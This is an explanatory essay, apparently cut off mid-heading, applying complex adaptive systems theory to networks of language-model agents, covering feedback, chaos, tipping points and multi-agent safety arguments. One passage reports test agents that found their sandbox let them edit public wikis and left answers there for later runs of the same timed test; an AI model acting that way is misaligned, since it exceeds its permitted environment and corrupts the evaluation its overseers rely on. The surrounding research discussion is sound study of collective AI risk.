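# Complex Adaptive Systems Theory and Networks of Autonomous Software Agents: Amplification, Divergence and Unpredictability

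## What complex adaptive systems are and how agent networks resemble them

A complex adaptive system consists of many members that interact locally, without central direction, and change their behaviour in response to one another. Economies, ecosystems, immune systems and ant colonies are the usual examples. The theory took shape in the 1980s, when researchers from several sciences began to ask what such different systems have in common. One of their main conclusions was that knowing every member well is not enough to predict what the population will do.

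In the 2020s engineers began to connect software agents in large numbers. An agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a task, and most now run on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Agents read one another's messages, edit the same files and use the same websites, so the theory of complex adaptive systems seems to apply to them. Researchers had already tried the theory on "computational ecosystems" of simpler programs in the 1980s. Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, counts AI systems among the complex systems and argues that examining components in isolation will miss some of their behaviour. If so, testing one agent thoroughly may not show how a thousand of them will behave together.

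### Holland's definition

John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, did much to define the field. He is best known for genetic algorithms, a search method that combines pairs of good solutions to produce new ones. In the early 1980s, he joined a small group of physicists, economists and biologists who wanted to know what markets, cities, brains and immune systems have in common (Forrest and Mitchell, 2016). Their discussions helped set the mission of the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, the first institution devoted to a science of complexity.

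*Studying Complex Adaptive Systems* (Holland, 2006) defines these systems as having large numbers of components, or agents, "that interact and adapt or learn". Holland described four features that they share. Parallelism means that the agents send and receive signals at the same time. Conditional action means that an agent's actions depend on the signals it receives, and an action may itself be a signal to another agent. Modularity means that agents combine small groups of rules to handle situations that no single rule covers, much as a programmer combines subroutines. Adaptation means that the rules change, usually in ways that improve performance.

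An adaptive agent has to work out which of its many earlier actions contributed to a much later success, as a chess player must after a win. It also has to find new rules that are plausible given its experience, because nearly all rules drawn at random will fail. Holland built model agents that did both. Their rules bid against one another to act, each winning rule transferred its bid to the rules whose signals had set it up, and a genetic algorithm crossed strong rules to replace weak ones. The agents also had to refill reservoirs, the equivalent of food, that drained at a constant rate.

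Holland thought the usual scientific method of studying a thing's parts and adding up what they do would fail for complex adaptive systems: "The interactions as well as the parts must be studied." He preferred to simulate the population on a computer and watch it. In the Santa Fe Institute's artificial stock market of the 1990s, he and his colleagues replaced the perfectly rational traders of standard economics with traders that learned to forecast prices. Forrest and Mitchell report that the simulated market reproduced several features of real markets that had puzzled economists. The model was highly simplified, and Holland valued such models for the mechanisms they exposed, whether or not they forecast anything.

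### Feedback in an ant colony

Harvester ants in the deserts of the American Southwest show how a population can regulate itself with nobody in charge. An ant loses water while it searches for seeds and regains water from the seeds it eats, so a colony that sends out too many ants when food is scarce loses more water than it regains. *The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information* (Prabhakar, Dektar and Gordon, 2012) models how colonies adjust the number of ants they send out. A forager returning with a seed touches antennae with the ants waiting in a narrow entrance tunnel, and those contacts prompt the waiting ants to leave. When food is plentiful, foragers find seeds and return sooner, so more ants go out.

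Their model tracks the rate at which ants leave the nest, and updates it at each short time step:

new rate = old rate − *q* × (ants that just left) + *c* × (ants that just returned with food) − *d*

The rate never falls below a small minimum, because a few ants leave even when none come back. The number of ants that leave at each step is random, with the rate as its average. The constant *c* sets how much each returning ant raises the rate. The constant *q* sets how much each departure lowers it, since one fewer ant in the tunnel is ready to go, and *d* sets how quickly the rate falls when nothing happens.

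The equation contains both positive and negative feedback. In positive feedback, a change causes more change in the same direction. Where seeds are plentiful, more ants going out leads to more ants returning, which sends still more out. This kind of feedback can make small changes large. In negative feedback, a change causes its own correction, as when each ant's departure lowers the rate of further departures. This usually steadies a system, though it can also overshoot.

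The researchers tested the model in 62 field trials, in which they stopped foragers from returning for about three minutes and filmed the result. The flow of ants out of the nest dropped, then recovered with a lag once the foragers came back. With *c* fitted to each trial, the simulated flow followed the real one reasonably well, although departures tracked returns more closely in the simulation than in real colonies. A rule about single ants was therefore enough to get the colony's activity roughly right, so calling a population complex does not mean its behavior can't be calculated. One researcher interviewed for Complexity Explorer, the Santa Fe Institute's teaching site, recalled joking with Holland that they ought to call these things "systems capable of producing complexity". The interviewee gave the example of oil, whose worldwide consumption follows a stable, fairly predictable path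 while its price does not, even though both come out of the same economy.

### How a language-model agent works

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its developers set its parameters, the numbers inside the function, by training it on a huge amount of text, and these stay fixed in ordinary use. The model takes in text and produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A 500-token answer takes 500 such steps, and each step depends on all the tokens before it.

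The context is the text that goes into the model. It starts with a prompt, which sets out the agent's role and task, and grows as the agent reads and writes. The model has no other record of what has happened. For an agent to remember anything between runs, its developers must give it a memory, typically a file or database where it stores notes that it can later copy back into its context. Developers also give it tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the context. An agent is this loop of reading, writing and acting, repeated until the task is done. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition in *Conversable Complexity*, reserving the word "agentic" for models with lasting memory, shared tools and the ability to act unprompted or to decline to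 act. They argue that a model without these is largely static, however complicated it is internally.

Randomness comes from how the program picks each token. The model gives each candidate token a score, and the program turns the scores into probabilities proportional to *e*^(score/*T*), where *T* is a setting called the temperature. If two tokens' scores differ by one point, the higher-scoring token is about 2.7 times as likely as the other at a temperature of 1, and about 7.4 times as likely at 0.5. At a temperature of 0, the program always picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

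On shared servers, greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same question, though it should always give the same one. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can slightly change a sum. A server groups many users' requests into batches, and the order depends on the batch size, which users can't predict because they don't know how busy the server will be. The differences are tiny, but one can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the answers may have little in common after that. The paper also shows how to fix the problem by rewriting the calculations so that batch size doesn't affect the results, which helps researchers who run models on their own machines. Users of commercial models have less control. According to the *Claude 5 Sonnet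 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, Claude 5 Sonnet silently ignores any temperature a user sets.

### From agents to networks

An agent's output becomes another agent's input when it sends a message, writes to a file that the other agent later opens, or uses a tool they share. In a shared booking system, for example, one agent's reservation leaves fewer seats for the rest. Researchers represent such a population as a network in which each agent is a node and each channel of influence is a link. An agent's degree is the number of other agents it is linked to, and a hub is a node with an unusually high degree. In a team of ten where nine workers report to one coordinator, the coordinator has degree nine and each worker has degree one. An error by the coordinator can therefore reach everybody in a single step, while a worker's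 error has to pass through the coordinator before it reaches the other workers. If all ten talk to each other, every agent has degree nine and there is no hub. Mean-field theory, which replaces the many individual influences on an agent with their average, suits networks like this, where links are spread evenly.

Agents can form a network with little more than a shared place to write. Between 24 May and 22 June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing made about fifteen thousand edits to a few small German wikis. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) analysed the record in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*. Each agent sat in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and answered a timed series of questions that required figures from public statistics sites. The agents found that the sandbox let them edit the wikis, and they began to leave questions and answers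 there for other runs of the same test. Nobody had asked them to cooperate. An agent was typically active for about two hours and kept nothing afterwards, but its pages stayed up for about fifteen days before the moderator removed them, so any information that passed from one group of agents to the next went through those pages. Biologists use the term stigmergy for coordination through traces left in a shared environment, such as the chemical trails that ants lay.

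Positive feedback appeared on the wiki too. There was no index, so new arrivals found pages through the list of recent edits. When agents added to a page that was new to them, 89% of the additions went to a page in the latest 100 lines of that list. Each edit put its page back at the top, where the next agent was more likely to choose it. De Marzo and colleagues built a simple simulation of this process, in which an agent starts a new page with probability 0.26 and otherwise picks one of the latest 100 lines at random. In the simulation, 2.8% of pages attracted at least 20 agents, compared with 3.1% on the real wiki. Crowding can therefore arise even if no agent prefers popular pages, as long as they all read the same list. In network terms, the list was the hub. The record does not show what the agents read, so their use of the list is inferred from where they wrote.

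### Where agent networks fit the definition

The wiki population had many members, local influence, feedback and no director. Many systems sold as "multi-agent" lack some of these features. According to *Agentic Hives* (2026), the designer who uses a popular toolkit such as AutoGen, CrewAI or MetaGPT fixes the number of agents and assigns the roles of planner, coder and reviewer, so the team has no principled way to adapt when the work changes. *Beyond Static Responses* (Haase and Pokutta, 2025) places systems of this sort at the fifth level of a six-level scale that starts with a model that only answers prompts. At the fifth level, a layer of organising software helps agents coordinate, divide up tasks and pursue shared goals. Only systems at the sixth level, complex adaptive systems, have a large, decentralised population that forms its own norms as its members change one another.

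Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, are stricter still. They require a society of agents to have individual objectives, common rules, autonomy, and a large population whose members interact over time, and they think that no existing system meets all these requirements. A coding team does not qualify because its members exist only to serve one goal. Chatbots that serve billions of people do not qualify because they do not influence one another. The interaction requirement also applies to complex adaptive systems, since the theory describes systems of interacting parts. The requirement for individual objectives applies less clearly, since harvester ants all work for the colony and few people would deny that the colony is a complex adaptive system.

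*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) raises a related objection, that language model agents have nothing at stake. It accepts that populations of these agents form conventions and pass on cascades, but argues that phenomena such as cooperation and defection exist only where an agent could do better for itself by acting against the group. Holland's model agents did have something at stake, because their reservoirs emptied. The objection is a serious problem for claims that agent populations reproduce bargaining or the overuse of common resources. It matters much less for copying and crowding, which an agent can do without gaining anything.

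Agent networks resemble complex adaptive systems less closely in learning and diversity. A language-model agent in use keeps the same parameters, so it stores what it learns in its context, its memory or the files around it. This is more limited than the rule-changing Holland had in mind, but a population can still change a good deal this way, as the wiki did even though all its authors forgot everything. Holland (1993) also described the agents of a complex adaptive system as diverse, whereas many software agents are copies of a single model with different prompts. Copies tend to react alike, so they may all make the same mistake at once.

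That shared origin also complicates discussion of emergence, the field's word for properties that belong to a whole population. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that emergence has occurred when a shorter description, one that leaves out the details of the parts, still predicts what the system does. For example, engineers can predict the flow of water from its mass and pressure without tracking individual molecules. Emergence in this sense need not be sudden or surprising. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In "knowledge-out" emergence, complex structure comes from simple parts under simple rules, as when silicon and oxygen atoms form a quartz crystal. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the parts adapt or learn, and much of the structure comes from a complex environment that they have absorbed. Examples include brains, economies and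 language models, which are trained on vast amounts of human writing. An agent population is knowledge-in at two levels, because its members had already learned from human text before they interacted. A pattern in the population may therefore come from their interaction or from habits they already shared. De Marzo and colleagues saw both on the wiki. Agents mostly copied the wording of the page in front of them, but an agent on a page that used only "confirmed" still wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time. For "R4", a label that the agents had coined on the wiki for the fourth round of a test, the corresponding figure was 5%.

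Agent networks are much easier to experiment on than ant colonies or markets, which nobody can rerun with one detail changed. Researchers can copy a population of software agents, reset it, replay it from a saved state with one sentence changed, or put the same question to the same agent a thousand times. Najarro and colleagues add that because the agents communicate in ordinary language, people can read their exchanges, edit an agent's memory to test the effect, and ask the agents why they acted. The agents' explanations may not be true, however. Replay is also only approximate where servers introduce small numerical differences, so researchers need to know how much identical runs vary before they attribute a change to their intervention.

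### Growing, parting and surprising

People who apply complexity theory to agents often claim together that small differences grow, that outcomes diverge and that nobody can predict what will happen. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

Amplification means that a small difference becomes larger as the members of a population act on one another. For example, a spark in dry grass ignites the blades next to it, which ignite their neighbours, and soon a field is burning. But a spark twice the size would have burned much the same field, and someone who knows the wind, the slope and the dryness of the grass can forecast the spread fairly well.

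Divergence means that two trajectories, the sequences of states a system passes through in two runs, start close together and move apart. For example, if two clocks show the same time at noon and one gains a second a day on the other, they differ by about six minutes after a year. The clocks do not interact, the gain stays at one second a day, and anyone can calculate the difference for any date in advance.

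A system is unpredictable when no one can say in advance, by a stated method and to a stated accuracy, what it will do. The toss of a fair coin is unpredictable in this sense. Each toss is independent of the last, so the unpredictability does not come from small differences growing or from paths separating. Predictability also depends on what one tries to predict. No one can reliably predict a single toss, but the share of heads in a thousand tosses will fall between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time.

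The weather shows amplification, divergence and unpredictability. Slight disturbances grow, nearly identical atmospheres become different, and forecasts fail beyond a couple of weeks. Mathematicians call such behaviour chaos when it arises in a system with no randomness. Holland thought chaotic effects would matter only occasionally in complex adaptive systems, because agents keep revising their information, much as forecasters correct their models with new measurements.

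*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment that shows amplification on its own. Fifty agents, all running on one OpenAI model, chose between two identical roads every day. Each road took 20 minutes plus up to 80 more, in proportion to the share of agents on it, so an even split was best for the group. In the version without traffic reports, each agent knew only its own road and travel time on recent days. One run began with a random split of 21 to 29, which became 29 to 21 on the second day. All 29 agents on the slower road then switched, while 19 of the 21 on the faster road stayed. The third day's split was 2 to 48, so the gap had grown from 8 agents to 46. Switching was a sensible correction for each agent, but the negative feedback overshot because they all switched at once.

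From then on, nearly all the agents changed roads every morning, and the same happened in the other nine runs. Travel times averaged 96 minutes, compared with 60 for an even split. The difference had grown almost as large as it could, yet a forecaster could predict the traffic with the single rule that, on average, 96% of the agents would take whichever road had been emptier the day before.

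## The view that agent populations cannot be predicted from their parts

The belief that groups of agents are hard to predict is older than language models. In *On agent-based software engineering*, Jennings (2000) recommended building large software systems out of agents but thought the approach had two intrinsic drawbacks. He wrote that the outcomes of agents' interactions were "inherently unpredictable", and that predicting the behaviour of a whole system from its components was extremely difficult and sometimes impossible.

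Nicholas Jennings, then a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, traced both drawbacks to the flexibility he valued in agents. An agent decides while it is running which of its goals need help, which other agents to ask and when. The others may agree, refuse or negotiate. A designer therefore can't list the interactions in advance, let alone their results. Jennings drew these conclusions from more than a decade of building such systems, not from an experiment or theorem, and he was writing about agents in general. He noted that designers of particular systems avoided the problem by using negotiation protocols that they could analyse mathematically, fixed organisational structures, or limits on how agents could interact. Each of these methods reduced the flexibility that made agents worth using.

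Physicists, sociologists and economists have given more exact reasons for pessimism about prediction. Small errors can grow exponentially, crowds can change their behaviour suddenly, agents that adapt to one another may never settle into a stable pattern, and a group can behave badly even when every agent in it behaves well. These are strong arguments against detailed long-range forecasts and against predicting a group's behaviour from tests of single agents. None of them rules out prediction altogether, which would take something closer to computational irreducibility, the claim that we can learn what some systems will do only by running them.

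### Errors that grow exponentially

In a chaotic system, trajectories that start close together move apart faster the further apart they already are. Hastings, Hom and colleagues (1993), in *Chaos in Ecology*, take this sensitivity to the starting point as the best working definition of chaos. If *d*(0) is a small initial distance between two trajectories, the distance after a time *t* is roughly

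*d*(*t*) = *d*(0) × *e*^(λ*t*)

The number λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the average rate at which small distances grow. If λ is positive they grow exponentially, and if it is negative they shrink. The same formula describes a forecast, with the error in the initial measurement as *d*(0). A forecaster who sets *d*(*t*) to the largest tolerable error and solves for *t* obtains the forecast horizon, the time after which the forecast is no longer good enough:

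*T* = (1/λ) × ln(tolerance / initial error)

Suppose that errors double in every round of interaction, which makes λ equal to ln 2, or about 0.69. A forecaster knows the share of agents that favour some proposal to within 0.001 and wants a forecast accurate to within 0.1. The error grows a hundredfold and reaches that limit after about 6.6 rounds. Measuring the starting share ten times as precisely adds only about 3.3 rounds. A forecast for fifty rounds would need an initial error of about 10^−16, roughly the size of the rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic.

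The logarithm in the second formula makes this kind of error much worse than the ordinary kind. If a clock gains a second a day, reducing the gain to a tenth of a second makes the clock reliable for ten times as long. In a chaotic system, reducing the error tenfold extends the forecast by only a fixed number of rounds, however long the forecast already was.

Sensitive dependence therefore limits forecasts that are both detailed and long-range. Detailed forecasts remain possible up to a horizon determined by λ. Beyond that horizon, a forecaster may still know which states are more likely, because the system may visit some much more often than others. Errors also stop growing at some point, since a share of agents can't go below 0 or above 1. For example, nobody can forecast the weather in Paris for a particular day next July, but that day will almost certainly be warmer than a day in January.

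The argument also needs a positive λ, and interaction doesn't always produce one. The traffic experiment of Ezaki and colleagues began with rapid amplification and then settled into a regular alternation. Since λ is a long-run average, early growth is not evidence of chaos.

Randomness makes the Lyapunov exponent λ hard to apply to language-model agents, so researchers looking for chaos in committees of these agents have to show that a perturbation drives runs further apart than chance alone does. Hammond, Chan and colleagues wrote in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that they knew of no chaotic dynamics in the most advanced AI systems, although mathematicians had found such dynamics in many models of simpler learning agents.

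### A crowd at a tipping point

A small difference can greatly change the outcome even in a system that is not chaotic. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes a hundred people in a square who might riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before he or she joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 starts rioting alone, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all hundred are rioting.

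If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody else will join a single rioter, and the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold rises from 49.50 to 49.51, which a survey of the crowd's attitudes would not have picked up. The sociologist Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

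A crowd that is more willing to riot on average can even riot less. A hundred people who would each join a riot once one other person had started are far more willing than Granovetter's first crowd, yet none of them will start.

An evenly spaced row of thresholds is contrived, so Granovetter also tried bell-shaped distributions with an average threshold of 25. When the thresholds were bunched closely around the average, few people rioted. As he spread them out, the number rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly a hundred at a standard deviation of about 12.2. Two crowds just either side of that value would have almost identical thresholds but very different numbers of rioters.

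Chance differences in who turns up have a similar effect. Granovetter supposed that thresholds in a city were spread evenly from 0% to 99% of a crowd, and that each crowd was a random sample of 100 inhabitants. If a sample matched the city exactly, everyone in it would riot. But 37% of samples contain nobody willing to go first, and another 14% contain one such person but nobody willing to go second, so more than half of the crowds produce at most one rioter. One city may therefore have a riot while another does not, even if their inhabitants have the same mix of thresholds.

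Friendships also affect how many people riot. Suppose that 48 people in a crowd of 100 are rioting, and a bystander will join once the share reaches 50%. If he counts everyone equally, he stays out. But if he knows 20 people in the crowd, 15 of whom are rioting, and gives each friend double weight, he counts 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. When Granovetter and his co-workers simulated such friendships, the crowd with the missing threshold barely changed, and seldom had more than five to ten rioters. Someone who knew only the thresholds would have predicted 100 rioters in the crowd with the complete row of thresholds, but with friendships included, the riot usually collapsed, most often to a single rioter.

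Although people often cite Granovetter's example as a reason why crowds are unpredictable, his model is a method of prediction. If *F*(*x*) is the fraction of people whose threshold is *x* or less, and *r*(*t*) is the fraction rioting at step *t*, then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

Anyone who knows *F* can repeat this step until the number stops changing, and can calculate the odds of each result for random samples. The example shows that a crowd's behavior cannot be predicted from its average member, or predicted confidently near a tipping point when the thresholds are known only roughly. The second limitation is serious in practice.

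The fragility also depends on people following their thresholds exactly. When Macy and Evtushenko (2020) added a little randomness to individual behaviour, the outcome became less sensitive to small changes in the crowd and so easier to predict. In the broken crowd, for instance, one of the people with threshold 2 may join a lone rioter by chance, and the chain continues. Most language-model agents have some such randomness, so a population of them is unlikely to be as fragile as Granovetter's crowd of 100.

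If a hundred copies of one model each wait until five others have acted, four initial actors will change nothing, but five will bring in everybody. Randomness would soften this effect a little, but a population of near-copies may still behave in a much more all-or-nothing way than a crowd of people with varied opinions.

### Acting on old information

Granovetter's rioters never change their minds once they have joined, so their numbers always settle, but agents that can reconsider may keep changing indefinitely, especially if their information is out of date. *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013) traces the study of this problem in software to 1988, when Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg wrote an equation for a large population of programs that choose between resources, such as computers on a network. In 1989, they and Jeffrey Kephart showed that simulations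 of such "computational ecosystems" agreed with the equation.

*Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics* describes the ingredients. The payoff from each resource depends on how many agents are using it, agents can only estimate these payoffs, and news about who is using what arrives late. For two resources, the core of the model is

rate of change of *f* = α × (ρ − *f*)

where *f* is the share of agents using the first resource, α is how often each agent reconsiders, and ρ is the share that would choose the first resource on the evidence they have. That evidence describes the situation a time τ ago. Suppose the first computer happens to be idle. Agents move to it, and they keep moving to it after it has filled up, because their reports still show it as idle. By the time the reports catch up it is badly overloaded, and everyone starts to leave, again for too long.

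Whether this overshoot dies away depends on how strongly the agents respond. Let *s* be the number of percentage points by which ρ falls when reported use of the first computer rises by one point. If *s* is less than 1, small imbalances die away however old the reports are. If each agent reconsiders once a minute on average, the balance becomes unstable when the reports are more than about 1.2 minutes old for an *s* of 2, or about 22 seconds old for an *s* of 5.

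Agents respond strongly when they all confidently agree on which resource is better. Doubt and disagreement spread their choices out. *Beliefs and Cooperation* reports the same effect in a related model, where agents decide whether to contribute to a group effort. For agents with "opportunistic" expectations, long delays and low uncertainty made the equilibrium unstable, and adding uncertainty or diversity could make it stable again whatever the delay. This is another case in which making individuals less predictable makes the group more predictable. The drawback in the resource model is that very uncertain agents spread themselves evenly over the resources even when some are better.

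Regular oscillation is wasteful but easy to forecast. If both resources get worse as they fill up, the equation produces steady cycles at most. It can produce chaos when a resource improves with use up to a point and then becomes crowded, the delay is long, and the agents respond sharply. A shared store of recently used data might behave like this, since it becomes more useful as programs fill it but slows down when too many read from it. Kephart, Hogg and Huberman found that agents with similar aims could fall into oscillation or chaos that left all of them worse off.

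None of the agents in these models is malicious or faulty. According to *handling emergent resource use oscillations*, when nobody is in charge, dysfunctions can arise as "the collective effect of locally reasonable decisions". Someone who tested one agent alone would find that it sensibly picks the less crowded computer. But an engineer who also knew α, τ, the payoffs and the agents' uncertainty could use the equation to work out whether the population would settle, cycle or turn chaotic. In the chaotic case, the engineer could predict that use would fluctuate, but not its exact level beyond the forecast horizon.

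### Learning from a learner

Learning makes agent populations harder still to predict, because each agent adapts to a situation that the others' learning keeps changing. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found chaos in rock-paper-scissors. Two simulated players played repeatedly, choosing each move with some probability. When a move did better than a player's average, that player used it more often, with the increase proportional to how much better it did and how often the player already used it. A win was worth 1 and a loss −1. In a tie, one player received a small bonus and the other lost the same amount, so one player's gain was always the other's loss.

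With no bonus for ties, the probabilities cycled in regular patterns. With a bonus of 0.25, the result depended on where the players started. Sato and colleagues started the first player at 50% rock and varied the split between paper and scissors. Learning was chaotic when that player began with 1%, 2% or 3% paper and regular with 4% or 5%. The largest Lyapunov exponent, from the 1% start, was about 0.049, so small errors doubled roughly every 14 units of the model's time. With a bonus of 0.5, the 4% start became chaotic too. Regular and chaotic starting points lie so close together that the researchers thought it impossible to say in advance which behaviour an arbitrary start would produce.

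Each player's average payoff over a long game remained predictable. It was the same as if both had chosen rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, which is the game's Nash equilibrium, the pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Payoffs in individual rounds varied more than they would have at equilibrium. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the players' average winnings but not their next hundred moves.

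Sato and colleagues also gave a reason why clever agents might be harder to predict than simple ones. If one player's learning followed a regular pattern, an opponent who spotted it could exploit it, and the first player would then have to change. They conjectured that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at a Nash equilibrium or in chaos, because in both cases neither player can gain by forecasting the other. This is still a conjecture, and it applies to competitors rather than to agents that want to coordinate, which have good reason to make themselves predictable.

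To find out how common chaos is, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated two-player games at random, with 50 possible moves for each player. A player kept a score for every move and updated it each round:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + payoff the move would have earned

Here α is the rate at which the player forgets. The player then chose each move with probability proportional to *e*^(β × score), where β sets how strongly the player favours high-scoring moves. The program that runs a language model picks tokens by the same formula, with 1/*T* in place of β. Economists have found that learning rules of this kind describe people's play in simple games fairly well.

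Learning settled down when the players forgot quickly and their interests were directly opposed. It tended to become cyclic or chaotic when they had long memories and one player's payoff was unrelated to the other's. In the most complicated cases, a move could almost disappear for long periods, with a probability as low as 10^−72, and then suddenly become popular. Galla and Farmer suspected that some games are unlearnable by any method. Forecasting from past data works when a system's movements have only a few independent dimensions. The amount of data needed rises steeply with the number of dimensions, and Sato and colleagues estimated that it becomes enormous beyond about five.

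Of all these arguments, high-dimensional chaos comes closest to ruling out prediction, because the players' moves become practically indistinguishable from noise, but some regularities remain. Payoffs fluctuated in clusters, with calm and turbulent periods, much as they do in financial markets. Galla and Farmer could also use the players' memory, the strength of their preferences and how far their interests conflicted to predict the type of behaviour.

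Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the analysis from two players to any number *p*. They wanted something like the Reynolds number, which engineers use to judge whether a flow of water will be smooth or turbulent. When the players' payoffs are unrelated and each player has very many possible moves, learning settles on a single outcome only if

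α/β > √(*e* × (*p* − 1))

where *e* is about 2.72. For two players the right-hand side is 1.65, and for eleven it is 5.2. If β is 0.05, two players can remember roughly the last 12 rounds and still settle, while eleven players can remember only about the last four. For competing players, the unstable region grows without limit as players join, so Sanders and colleagues suggested that chaos may be the normal condition of complicated games with many players.

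Players with common interests and long memories do settle, but on one of many possible outcomes, depending on where they start. This is a milder form of unpredictability, because someone who watches the early rounds may be able to tell which outcome the group will reach, and the group stays there once it does.

These games are very different from networks of language-model agents. Sanders and colleagues could simulate at most five players, with four moves each, and for larger numbers of players they relied on a calculation that assumes infinitely many moves. Every player's payoff depended on every other player, whereas most agents in a large network deal with only a few others. The payoffs were also random, unlike those in real tasks, which have structure. Language-model agents don't update a table of scores, so nobody knows what value of α would describe them. An agent with an extensive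 file of notes may have a long memory in the relevant sense, while one that starts afresh with each task has almost none. Hammond and colleagues listed as an open question whether chaos in idealised learning rules carries over to the methods engineers use.

Agents can, however, be in a game that nobody set up. In Sato and Crutchfield's *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, each learner treats the others as part of its environment and shares no knowledge with them. The equations of a game still emerge, because each learner's actions change the environment in which the others learn. Two companies' purchasing agents bidding for the same supplies would be in this position even if neither company knew that the other was using an agent.

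### Well-behaved agents and badly behaved groups

Developers mostly test AI systems one at a time. People who worry about AI safety conclude that if a group's behaviour doesn't follow from its members' behaviour in isolation, agents that each pass every test may still do harm together. Hammond and colleagues make this point about networks, where a system may "function as intended *locally*" while contributing to serious harm globally.

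Their clearest example is a mathematical result about Q-learning, a standard method by which a program learns from rewards. Under modest conditions, an agent that uses it alone is certain to reach the best possible policy. When several agents with partly conflicting interests use it together, they can cycle indefinitely without settling on a policy. The proof for a single agent gives more assurance than any test could, but it no longer holds once a second agent is learning. Something similar happens in second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Economists like this design because honest bidding is always the best strategy, but automatic bidding agents that learn from experience can be unstable and fail to settle on honest bids.

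The survey's best-known case from outside the laboratory is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. High-speed trading programs bought and sold in response to one another faster than people could intervene. Later studies concluded that the programs did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. The crash is therefore good evidence that fast automated agents can make an existing disturbance worse, but weaker evidence that well-behaved agents can create a disaster without one.

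An experiment in the same survey suggests that the errors of a chain of model calls can sometimes be predicted from a single step. Hammond and colleagues had one language model, GPT-3.5, rewrite each of 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, such as a version for teenagers. After each rewrite, the model tried to answer ten factual questions about the original article. Correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, an average loss of about 6% of the remaining correct answers per rewrite. A test of one rewrite would probably have looked acceptable to anyone who did not calculate the cumulative loss. But the errors accumulated without any unpredictable interaction, so someone who had carefully measured the loss from one rewrite could have made a fair estimate of the loss from eight by compounding it.

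The boldest version of the argument is that a group might acquire abilities or goals that none of its members has, as a termite colony can build a mound that no single termite could. Hammond and colleagues imagine separate programs for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and synthesising chemicals that could together design dangerous compounds, a task well beyond any one of them. They also imagine moderation programs on a social network that gradually shift users' politics, although each is designed only to raise engagement or remove unwanted posts. They call this part of their survey speculative, and they knew of no case in which advanced AI agents had formed a collective agent of this kind.

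In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (2026), Ben Bariach of the University of Oxford and Harry Law of the Cosmos Institute define an unruly swarm as a population whose interactions produce behaviour "that cannot be predicted by aligning agents individually". Aligning an agent here means making it act in accordance with human values. They expect such swarms because a collection of aligned agents is not necessarily an aligned collective, and because no shared environment will contain only aligned agents.

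Bariach and Law's main illustration is a harbour with a hundred fishing boats. A radio warning reports whales in the area. Ninety boats turn back, and the ten that carry on return with all the fish. Fewer captains are likely to heed the next warning. The story is persuasive support for the second reason, since it shows how a minority without scruples can put everyone else at a disadvantage for having them. It gives little support to the first, because the ten captains were not well behaved. It also doesn't illustrate unpredictability, since anyone who knew how the catch was divided could have guessed that fewer captains would heed the next warning. Bariach and Law's own remedy, more attention to the conditions and incentives under which agents meet, depends on incentives having foreseeable effects.

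People who hold this view think that safer agents probably make for a safer population but do not guarantee one, so they do not claim that testing individual agents is useless. This is a sensible reading of the theoretical evidence, which shows that good agents can form a bad group but not how often they do. Q-learning agents don't always cycle, for example, and agents with old information often settle down.

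The safety argument rules out certifying a population by testing its members separately, but it still allows testing them together, which Hammond and colleagues want done much more. Because simulating a large population of the most advanced agents would cost too much, they suggest training smaller models to imitate the advanced ones within a restricted domain and running the population with those. They say the hard part is making such a simulation accurate enough to predict real behaviour while keeping it simple enough to analyse.

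## The view that collective behaviour can be calculated from measured agents

Many physicists are more optimistic about prediction. They can calculate when a piece of iron will become magnetic without tracking its individual atoms, and some think a similar calculation works for software agents. Physicists have studied human opinion in this way for decades. In *Opinion dynamics*, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) describe the aim as tracing large-scale regularities back to the interactions of many individuals, each modelled as relatively simple. For agents, this means measuring how one responds to others and using that to calculate what a thousand will do.

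### Systems that have no shortcut

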